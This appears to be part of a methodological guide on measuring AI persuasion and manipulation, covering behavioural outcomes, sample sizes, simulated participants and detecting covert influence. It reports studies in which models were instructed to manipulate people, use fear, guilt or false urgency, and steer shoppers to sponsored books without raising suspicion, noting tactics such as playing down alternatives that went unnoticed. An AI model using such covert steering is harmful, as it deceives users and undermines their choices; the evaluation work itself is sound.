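| "Did this change your mind?" | How much change people claim, and sometimes which of two systems influenced them more | How far people moved, or even in which direction |
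| "What would you have thought without it?" | What people believe the effect was | The actual effect, unless a control group confirms the answers |
| "How persuasive was this message?" | How convincing a message seems | Which message persuades people more |
| "Was the AI fair, objective or trustworthy?" | What people think of the AI, and how a design changes that | Whether the AI was fair, or whether it influenced them |

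## Choose a behaviour to measure

Suppose a comparison between random groups shows that a chatbot raised average support for the congestion charge by 7 points. We still wouldn't know whether anyone will sign a petition, give money to the campaign or vote differently. To find out, evaluators need a behavioural measure, which records what people do, such as choosing, paying or signing, rather than what they say about themselves. They have to decide which behaviour to record, how much should be at stake, which group to compare against, how long to wait and how many people to recruit.

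They also need to check that a measure with "behavioural" in its name records behaviour. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, scored 120 people on a "behavioural vulnerability index" combining how often they complied with an AI, how badly they judged its trustworthiness and how emotionally they reacted. A higher score could mean that people did more of what the AI suggested, or only that they reacted more emotionally. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, list the use of throwaway plastic among their behavioural measures, but asked people to report it themselves.

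### The behaviour

Each kind of behaviour avoids some of the errors in self-reports and brings a new one.

| Behaviour | Reporting error it avoids | New error it brings |
|---|---|---|
| A choice with a real payoff, such as keeping a book or taking cash | Praising an option one wouldn't pay for | A small payoff may not be worth much thought |
| Donation | Claiming generosity that costs nothing | The amount also depends on what people can spare and whether they trust the charity |
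| Petition signature | Claiming support one wouldn't act on | Some supporters never sign petitions, and some people sign to be polite |
| Investment | Claiming confidence in advice one wouldn't follow | The amount also reflects people's appetite for risk |
| Switching an answer after advice | Misremembering the first answer | People may switch because the advice was good, or on second thoughts |
| A later judgement made without the AI | Overlooking what one has picked up from the AI | Influence fades, other things happen and some people don't come back |
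| Records from real use | Answering to please a researcher | People choose whether to use the AI, so users may differ from non-users to begin with |

If researchers know which option is best for a participant, a choice with a real payoff can show that persuasion left her worse off. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers assigned participants a set of values and paid them $1 each time they ended up with the option that best fitted those values. Other participants, or OpenAI's o3 model, tried to persuade them to choose a different one. Anyone who gave up her best option lost a dollar, whatever she thought of the conversation. But the researchers had to drop 182 of 413 trials because the participant hadn't initially picked her best option. If people find it that hard to apply assigned values, some of the later switches may be mistakes rather than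 the result of persuasion.

Counting switched answers has a different problem, because sensible people change their answer when they get good advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a design that helps with this. People answered questions, heard a case from another participant or a language model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers assigned the persuaders' positions at random, so the human persuaders argued against their own answer in 48% of trials. Random assignment lets evaluators compare how often people switch to right answers with how often they switch to wrong ones. If the two rates are similar, people are following the advice without judging it well. Evaluators also need a group that answers twice without advice, to see how many people would have switched anyway.

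Politeness towards the AI can't explain judgements that people make later without it, such as the estimates in the experiment with moving dots. Measuring these judgements also doesn't require people to know what they have learned.

Some records from real use are still self-reports, even though nobody is performing for a researcher. On the forum r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) treats these awards as confirmed changes of mind. But a delta is a public answer to "Did this change your mind?", so it has all the weaknesses of that question. A company that runs a chatbot could get better evidence by randomly assigning its users to different versions and recording what they later buy or sign. It would need their consent and would see only what they did on its own service.

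### The stake

An action that takes no effort is little more than another answer on a questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions that took some effort to sign. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI model tried to persuade people to sign a petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition. Those who were willing went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Only people who completed every step counted as signing.

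People whom an AI had tried to persuade to sign a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral subject. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment, about 8 pence on average, and made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, on a tedious task that raised money for it. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Because these outcomes are on different scales, they can't show that influence shrinks as an action demands more of people. But an evaluator who had counted only signatures would have missed how little extra work people were willing to do.

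Researchers can vary the stake to test whether it matters. In this experiment the bonus ranged from £0.50 to £4. Among people with £2 or £4 to give, the AI raised donations by about 12 pence, or roughly 4% of what they had, which is close to the figure for everyone. The effect didn't disappear as the bonus grew, but even £4 is a small sum, and people had only just received it. Evaluators can't ethically put anyone's savings or health at risk, so they will usually have to guess how far results with small stakes apply to large ones.

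### The comparison group

Researchers can use the same behaviour to answer different questions by changing the comparison. Comparing the AI's persuasion with a neutral conversation shows how much difference the persuasion made. Comparing the AI with a human persuader shows whether it is better at persuasion than people are, and comparing it with a version that has one ability removed can show whether that ability matters.

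*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses all three comparisons in four experiments in which AI models and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

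The AI models beat every group of humans. They moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for weeks. Debaters who then practised against the AI still lost to it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over these debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could say in the time available.

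The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked about the charity with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

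Comparing the AI with the canvassers alone would have shown that the AI did better, but not whether the canvassers had raised any extra money at all, so the researchers needed the neutral group. They also needed the canvassers as a benchmark for the 21 pence. The result applies to typed conversations between strangers, and canvassers might do better in person, where they can build rapport.

### The delay

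Most studies measure behaviour within minutes of the conversation, when influence is strongest and people are most likely to act out of politeness. Measuring later reduces the effect of politeness, but real influence also fades.

Hackenburg and colleagues later invited everyone from the expert-persuader experiments back. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated.

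Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but a weaker one for the other 11, which may have been real influence that faded or partly politeness. The donation experiment leaves the same doubt, which an extra follow-up might have helped to settle. If the charity itself wrote to participants a week later without mentioning the study, those who had given only to please the researchers might keep the money.

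The right delay before measuring also depends on the harm an evaluator is worried about. A person can send money to a fraudster within minutes, so an immediate measure makes sense for that risk. If the concern is a vote two months away, the evaluator needs to know how much of the effect remains after two months.

### The number of participants

Suppose 30% of the control group would sign a petition in favour of the congestion charge, and an evaluator wants to detect a rise to 35%. By convention, a study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. It should also have only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

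n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 35% and 30%:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

The study therefore needs about 2,740 people in all, plus some to replace those who drop out. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32.5% would take about 5,400 people per group. For the same reason, studies with long delays need many more people. An effect that has shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 takes about 46 times as many people to detect.

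Studying attitudes costs much less than studying behaviour because it takes fewer participants. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, about 200 people per group are enough to detect a 7-point difference. A signature records only yes or no, so each person supplies less information. Evaluators on a small budget may therefore be tempted to measure attitudes and assume that behaviour follows, or to run a small behavioural study and treat a failure to find an effect as reassuring.

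### A large test of manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured both beliefs and behaviour. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two food supplements. About a third of all participants then read a set of cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the subject with the AI for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal, such as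 winning support for the proposal. They also told it to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants and to avoid deception with the other half.

Everyone then gave their view again and made two decisions. The first was whether to commit in principle, by signing a petition in the policy studies or asking to consult an adviser in the others. The second was whether to commit money, by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, investing an extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of their supplement. They then answered questions about the AI, and the researchers told them what had been fictional.

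The results are odds ratios. In the policy studies, 481 people signed a petition for the AI's side after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions and 712 didn't, so the odds of signing were 481 ÷ 712, or 0.68. Among people who read the cards, 409 signed a petition for the cards' side and 809 didn't, so the odds were 0.51. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.34. The signing rate was 40.3% in the first group and 33.6% in the second, so people who talked to the AI were about 20% more likely to sign, not 34%.

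The table compares the AI that had manipulative instructions with the cards, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. "Reversed" covers people who started opposed to the AI's or the cards' position and crossed to the other side of the scale. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

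| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their view | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Strengthened their view | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Signed or asked for advice | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Committed money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

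In several areas, the AI changed people's beliefs without detectably changing some of the behaviours measured. In health, the AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it had no clear effect on whether they asked for advice or paid for a trial. In finance, it changed both beliefs and investments, but not requests for advice. In public policy, it changed beliefs and whether people signed, but its effect on donations was not statistically significant.

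The study may have been too small to detect an effect on donations. In the policy studies, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions, compared with 12.1% after reading the cards. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 2,700 people per group, and Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,200. When the AI had no manipulative instructions, the odds ratios for signatures and donations were both 1.25, but only the one for signatures was statistically significant, because donations were rarer and the same ratio was therefore harder to distinguish from chance.

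The combined figures also don't show the large differences between countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. For example, Indian participants in the policy studies were more likely to sign and donate, although fewer of them strengthened their view.

### Manipulative cues and success

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the AI's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't.

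The outcomes, however, were nearly the same. With the instructions, 40.3% of people signed and 14.7% donated, compared with 38.8% and 14.6% without them. In finance and health, the instructions did make the AI more successful on some measures of belief, but the researchers didn't count the cues there. So the number of cues did not consistently predict success, and an evaluator can't use one to estimate the other.

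People changed their views less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But nobody assigned these cues at random. The AI may have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting, which would make the guilt a result of the failure to persuade, not its cause. The counts are also imprecise. The language model was right about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Such errors would tend to hide a real link between the cues and persuasion.

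### What the petitions and cards measured

In the policy studies, participants saw only the petition that matched their final view. Someone who still opposed facial recognition after the AI had argued for it could sign only a petition against it. But Akbulut and colleagues count a signature or donation as a success only if it supports the side that the AI or the cards had argued for. The signing rate therefore depends on both how many people ended up on that side and how willing they were to act on their view.

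Suppose that after reading cards in favour of the congestion charge, 50 of 100 people support it and 30% of those supporters sign a petition for it, giving 15 signatures. After talking to a chatbot that argues for the charge, 70 of 100 people support it and 30% of them sign, giving 21. The number of signatures is higher only because more people support the charge. A lively conversation that changed nobody's mind could also produce 21 signatures, by getting 42% of the 50 supporters to sign. Evaluators can separate the two effects by offering everyone a petition for the charge and another against it, and counting the signatures on each. Signatures against the charge would fall if the chatbot had changed minds, but not if it had only made people more willing to sign.

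The investment decision doesn't show which way people were influenced, because they invested in a strategy they had chosen themselves, whichever fund it favoured. In the British version, they could gain £1 if the strategy did well or lose 50 pence if it did badly, so investing was the better bet unless a bad result was more than twice as likely as a good one. Some people may have invested because the conversation helped them understand the task, which wouldn't be evidence of harm.

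Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. This protected participants from real losses and meant that nobody already had an opinion of a charity or product. But people may be reluctant to give money to a group they have never heard of, and anyone who suspected that it was fictional had little reason to take the decision seriously. The petitions were also anonymous, so signing one was a smaller commitment than giving a name and email address to a real organisation.

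The cards also make the results harder to interpret, because they were persuasive themselves. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI was as effective as the cards, not that it had no effect. In health, 46% of people whose cards argued against their first preference switched, compared with 41% for the AI without manipulative instructions. An evaluator who saw only the odds ratio of 0.79 might conclude the AI was harmless, when it may have changed many people's choices.

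When the AI did beat the cards, we can't tell why, because a conversation also takes longer, holds people's attention, answers their questions and may contain more information. Conversation isn't always more persuasive, though. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which deep conversations with a chatbot persuaded people no better than a single basic argument.

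With two more groups, a neutral conversation and a set of neutral cards, evaluators could separate the effect of conversation from that of persuasion. Suppose the signing rates, this time for a single petition in favour of the charge, were:

| | Persuasive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 40% | 32% |
| Cards | 34% | 30% |

Persuasion adds 8 points in conversation and 4 points on cards, so the AI's advantage as a persuader is 4 points. Comparing only the two persuasive groups gives the AI a lead of 6 points, but 2 of those points come from having a conversation at all, since 32% sign after a neutral conversation and 30% after neutral cards.

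### When attitudes and actions disagree

If a chatbot changes people's attitudes but not their behaviour, the change in attitudes may still be real, because attitudes and behaviour may measure different things.

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and later eight persuasion strategies. The versions that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few versions, though, the true correlations could be above 0.5, so this is weak evidence that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated.

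Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others. The versions that people said they learned the most from also changed attitudes the most, but were no better at getting people to sign.

The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes moved mainly among those who hadn't already supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who had. A woman whose support for the congestion charge rises from 40 to 55 may still not care enough to sign anything. Her neighbour, whose support stays at 90, may sign because the chatbot asked him to. Evaluators who measured only attitudes or only signatures would miss one of these effects.

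*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, the review of 317 studies, found that the message that changes attitudes more usually changes behaviour more too. Conversations with AI may be an exception, or the petition experiments may have been too small to show this pattern. Until someone establishes which is true, evaluators who want to predict behaviour should measure it directly.

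Behavioural measures don't remove demand effects either. After an AI has spent several minutes urging her to sign a petition, a participant can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Giving her name and email address takes more effort than ticking a box, but she may still do it to be helpful. Researchers can check for this as they would when measuring attitudes, by hinting to a random half of each group what they expect.

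### Why simulated participants can't replace people

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate participants. The models' responses often differ from people's.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes tested this with about 1,200 real Americans, 1,200 simulated copies based on their answers, and 1,200 invented characters. They tried to persuade all three groups to live in a more environmentally friendly way, using either a chatbot or a written statement. After talking to the chatbot, real people's intentions rose by less than 2% of the scale, the copies' by about 11%, and the invented characters' by about 19%. A few minutes' conversation could hardly have changed how much plastic people used, and real people's answers about this stayed the same, but the copies' answers changed by about a fifth of the scale.

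Doudkin and colleagues also used 15,000 simulated conversations to choose the four most promising persuasion strategies for the main study. Hardly any of them made a detectable difference with real people.

Simulations do better when researchers give them more information. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British people read comments from an online forum and asked six models to predict how each person's view would change. When given people's starting views, five of the six models showed no consistent directional bias. But the models predicted more frequent and smaller changes than people actually made, and did not identify which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting views, their predictions failed.

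*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, which keeps an explicit record of a person's beliefs and updates it after each message. The simulation scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model. But another language model assigned these scores, and a conversation can look human without predicting what people would do. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulation changed which AI persuader ranked best. An evaluator who relied on one simulation could mistakenly approve the more persuasive of two chatbots.

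Random assignment may not work as usual in a simulation either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users are really observational studies, because something other than the treatment can differ between the groups. For example, a model told that someone has just spent ten minutes discussing a congestion charge might assume that she cares about traffic, and answer as if she does. The two groups would then differ in how much they care about traffic as well as in whether they had the conversation. Random assignment prevents this with real people because it can't change what they were like beforehand.

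Simulated participants can change how the persuader behaves. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because the simulated participants talked differently.

Another reason for doubt is an inference that none of these studies tested. Language models learn from what people write, including their explanations of why they changed their minds. If those explanations are often wrong, a model trained on them may reproduce what people believe about persuasion instead of how they actually react to it. It would then be least reliable for the kinds of influence that people don't notice.

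Simulated participants are still useful for finding out what an AI will say. Researchers can use them to check that a chatbot follows its instructions before any real person talks to it, or to provoke it into manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. But a simulated participant has no bonus to give away, so evaluators need real people to find out whether anyone would give one away.

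## Measure awareness separately from persuasion

A behavioural measure shows whether an AI changed what people did, but not whether they knew it was steering them. Evaluators have to ask them that. The question is worth asking even though people judge influence on themselves so badly, because noticing a sales pitch is a different task from judging its effect. A shopper can see that an assistant keeps praising the same book without knowing why she chose the one she did.

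Her answer shows whether she had a chance to protect herself, but not how much the assistant influenced her. Someone who doesn't realise that an assistant is promoting a product has little reason to check its claims or shop elsewhere. Noticing doesn't guarantee protection, since warnings failed to reduce the effect of the biased autocomplete. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how much the AI influenced people and how many of them noticed.

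### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both awareness and persuasion. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books therefore suited shoppers no better, on average, than the others, so about 20% of people should have chosen one if promotion had no effect.

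The researchers divided people into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. People in the other four groups each chatted with one of five AI models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. In the chat placement group, the sponsored book came first in each set of five recommendations, but the model had no instruction to favour it. In the persuasion group, the researchers told the model to steer people strongly towards sponsored books. They gave the same instruction in the labels group, but also warned people in advance and marked the sponsored books. In the concealment group, they told the model to persuade people without raising suspicion.

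| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no detectable difference to what people chose. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled. With about 80 people per model in each group, the researchers found no reliable differences between the five models, although under concealment the figures ranged from 28.7% for DeepSeek to 50.6% for Gemini.

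The results for the labels show why evaluators need to measure both outcomes. The labels raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points. That drop could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, though the labels may have helped somewhat. An evaluator who had measured only awareness would have called the labels a success. Concealment lowered both shares. The model lost about half of its advantage over the search page, but the share of people who reported bias also fell, almost to the level of the placement groups.

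The chatbots' methods may help explain why so few people noticed. The models heavily praised nearly every sponsored book, but the best predictor of a shopper choosing one was whether the models played down the alternatives, by adding caveats or describing them in a flat line or two. A shopper can spot heavy praise more easily than she can notice that a book she might have liked got a dull description. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the link between playing down alternatives and sponsored choices may not be causal.

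### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Anyone who said yes then saw all the books from their session and picked the ones the system had seemed biased towards. The detection score is the percentage of those picks that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

The 17.9% score is the share of people who reported bias (22.3%) multiplied by their average accuracy (80.1%), or 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179. It doesn't mean that 17.9% of people identified the sponsored books, because accuracy is the share of a person's picks that were sponsored. Someone who picked three books, two of them sponsored, scored 67%, while someone who picked a single sponsored book scored 100%, even if she had missed four others.

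The two parts are more informative than the combined score. In the persuasion group, most people said they noticed nothing, but those who noticed something usually knew what it was. Under concealment, fewer people reported bias, and those who did were 68.0% accurate. In the search group, those who reported bias were only 24.4% accurate, close to the 20% expected from picking books at random. Many of them may have been guessing, or had some other bias in mind, such as too many bestsellers.

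### A lower bound on unnoticed influence

Unnoticed influence is influence on people who don't report being steered. Salvi and colleagues don't say how many people both chose a sponsored book because of the chatbot and reported no bias, but their published percentages are enough to calculate a minimum.

Call a shopper "diverted" if she chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot but would have chosen an unsponsored one on the search page. The two groups differ by 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8 points, so at least 38.8% of people must have been diverted. (The true share is higher if the chatbot also put some people off sponsored books.) Only 22.3% of people reported bias. Even if every one of them was diverted, that leaves:

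38.8% − 22.3% = 16.5%

At least 16.5% of participants were diverted without reporting any bias. Sampling error could move this figure by up to about 9 points either way, but not to zero.

The share is at its minimum if everyone who reported bias had been diverted by the chatbot. If diverted people were as likely as anyone else to report bias, the share would be about 30% (38.8% × 0.777).

The result also depends on the baseline. The search page promoted sponsored books too, so comparing the chatbot with it slightly understates the chatbot's full effect. The 20% that would result from no promotion at all is a better baseline for measuring the full effect, and chat placement is better for isolating the effect of the instruction to persuade.

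| Group | Compared with | Diverted, at least | Reported bias | Diverted without reporting bias, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Search | 38.8% | 22.3% | 16.5% |
| Persuasion | Chat placement | 34.4% | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | No promotion (20%) | 41.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Concealed persuasion | Search | 18.3% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | Chat placement | 13.8% | 14.6% | 0% |
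| Concealed persuasion | No promotion (20%) | 20.7% | 14.6% | 6.1% |

The evidence for concealed persuasion is much weaker. The 3.7% is well within sampling error. It also comes from comparing two separate experiments, with the search group tested in January 2026 and the concealment group in February, so it depends on the two samples being alike. With chat placement as the baseline, the difference (13.8 − 14.6) is negative, so the minimum is zero.

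A minimum of zero means only that the percentages are compatible with everyone who was diverted having known about it. For that to be true, nearly all of the people who reported bias would have to have been diverted, which is hard to believe when about a tenth of people reported bias even in the placement groups. The calculation is better at proving that unnoticed influence exists than at comparing how much of it two systems cause. Here it gives the lower figure for the chatbot that people found harder to detect, because concealment also made that chatbot less persuasive.

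Individual-level data would narrow the range considerably. Salvi and colleagues plan to release theirs on publication. Anyone could then calculate the share of the persuasion group who chose a sponsored book and reported no bias, and subtract the 22.4% who would have chosen one on the search page anyway. If half of those who reported bias had chosen a sponsored book, that share would be about 50%, and the minimum would rise from 16.5% to nearly 28%. The data would also show whether people had noticed the chatbot promoting the book they chose. A shopper who noticed it promoting one thriller, but then took its advice to choose another sponsored thriller, would still have been diverted without noticing.

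Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) made part of this comparison in an earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. They had 528 British people talk to a shopping assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant steered a random half of them towards one book and the rest towards the other. Reversing the direction would have changed about 36% of choices. Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said the assistant had tried to influence them, so these two figures alone don't show that anyone was steered without noticing. But among the other 39%, choices also followed the steering, and somewhat more strongly.

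That is better evidence of unnoticed influence than the subtraction, though it isn't conclusive. People who already leaned towards the book the assistant was pushing may have been less likely to notice the push. If so, people who noticed nothing would tend to prefer that book even if the assistant had changed nobody's mind. Evaluators can check for this by asking people before the conversation which book they prefer.

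### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Suppose an evaluator reports that 70% of people noticed a chatbot arguing for the congestion charge. This figure means little without a second group that talks to an even-handed chatbot and answers the same question. The same is true of the 54% who recognised a biased chatbot in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues.

When someone says the persuasive chatbot was pushing a side, that is a hit. When someone says so about the even-handed one, it is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formula:

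d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. If people say "yes" equally often to both chatbots, d-prime is zero, however often they say it.

Imagine two versions of the question. Asked whether the chatbot "manipulated" them, 40% of people say yes about the persuasive chatbot and 10% about the even-handed one. Asked whether it "had an agenda", 70% and 31% say yes. The second question seems to reveal far more awareness, but d-prime is almost identical:

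z(40%) − z(10%) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03

z(70%) − z(31%) = 0.52 + 0.50 = 1.02

People could tell the chatbots apart equally well in both cases, but the milder wording made them readier to say yes. The theory measures that readiness separately with the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two z-values. A high criterion means people are reluctant to say yes, and here it falls from 0.77 to about zero.

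Werner and colleagues had no group without steering, so nobody can calculate d-prime from the 61% who said yes. They had also told everyone that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, which may have prompted suspicion. Their second question partly makes up for this, because 96.3% of those who said yes correctly named the book the assistant favoured, when guessing would have been right half the time. If the 3.7% who were wrong were guessing, about as many others probably guessed right, so roughly 57% of all participants knew which book it favoured.

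In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, too, every group saw some promotion. Both placement groups had sponsored books at the top of their recommendations, so participants in either group who reported bias may have been correct. If we still count the 10.7% of the chat placement group who reported bias as false alarms, d-prime is about 0.48 for persuasion, 0.99 for persuasion with labels and 0.19 for concealment. These figures measure how well people distinguished persuasion from placement, not how well they distinguished promotion from no promotion. A sixth group, using the same chatbot with no special treatment of sponsored books, would provide the missing false-alarm rate.

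The formula doesn't work if nobody in a group gives a false alarm, because z(0%) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, a 2026 study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials. With no false alarms among 50 people, this gives a rate of 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1%.

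D-prime can also show whether a warning helps people discriminate or just makes them suspicious of everything. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested several ways of alerting readers to slanted news. Highlighting the biased words raised readers' d-prime when they later looked for bias themselves. The other indicators, including a gauge of how biased an article was, had no significant effect on d-prime. Evaluators could test labels on a chatbot's recommendations in the same way.

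### How to ask

Researchers should ask the awareness questions after measuring the behavioural outcome, because asking about bias prompts people to look for it. Salvi and colleagues describe a survey that came before the final choice between the book and a cash payment, so its question about bias may have affected that choice. The awareness questions should also come before the researchers explain the study's purpose.

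An evaluator can start with an open question, such as "Did anything stand out about the assistant's recommendations?" People who mention the promotion in their answer noticed it without help. A rater who doesn't know which group each participant was in should sort these answers. The evaluator then asks a specific question, "Did the assistant try to get you to choose particular books?" This catches people who noticed the promotion but didn't think it worth mentioning, though it also produces more false alarms. Participants shouldn't be able to change their first answer after seeing the second question.

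Finally, people see the books from their session and mark which ones they think the assistant promoted. This shows whether those who said yes had noticed the actual promotion or something else. Asking everyone, including those who said no, is useful because some of them may identify the right books when they see the list. The evaluator should count both the promoted books that people identified and the ones they missed.

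Participants may also keep quiet about what they noticed. *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that people were often unwilling to admit that they suspected a deception or knew about it beforehand. Offering a reward and having them answer on a computer helped modestly. Werner and colleagues offered £2 for answering both of their questions correctly, but the right answer to the first was always "yes". If the study includes an unpromoted group, the evaluator can also pay for a correct "no", so that participants can't rely on "yes" being right. For the list of books, she can pay for each book classified correctly, so that participants have no reason to mark them all.

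The questions are still not fully reliable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, researchers have used such questions for decades without testing them experimentally. An evaluator can run a small test by including a group in which the promotion is impossible to miss. If many people in that group still say they noticed nothing, the problem is the question or their willingness to answer it.

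### Noticing without minding

The labels group in the book experiment comes close to such a test, but its result is hard to interpret. The researchers had warned these people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". Yet 60% said they noticed no bias. So many people are unlikely to have missed both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. Some may have thought that a shop is entitled to promote its products, and that "bias" means something worse.

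This weakens what we can conclude from the 16.5%. Those people were diverted without *reporting* bias, but some of them may have noticed the promotion and not minded. Whether they noticed matters a great deal for protecting people, because a shopper who knows the chatbot is selling and takes its advice anyway could have chosen differently.

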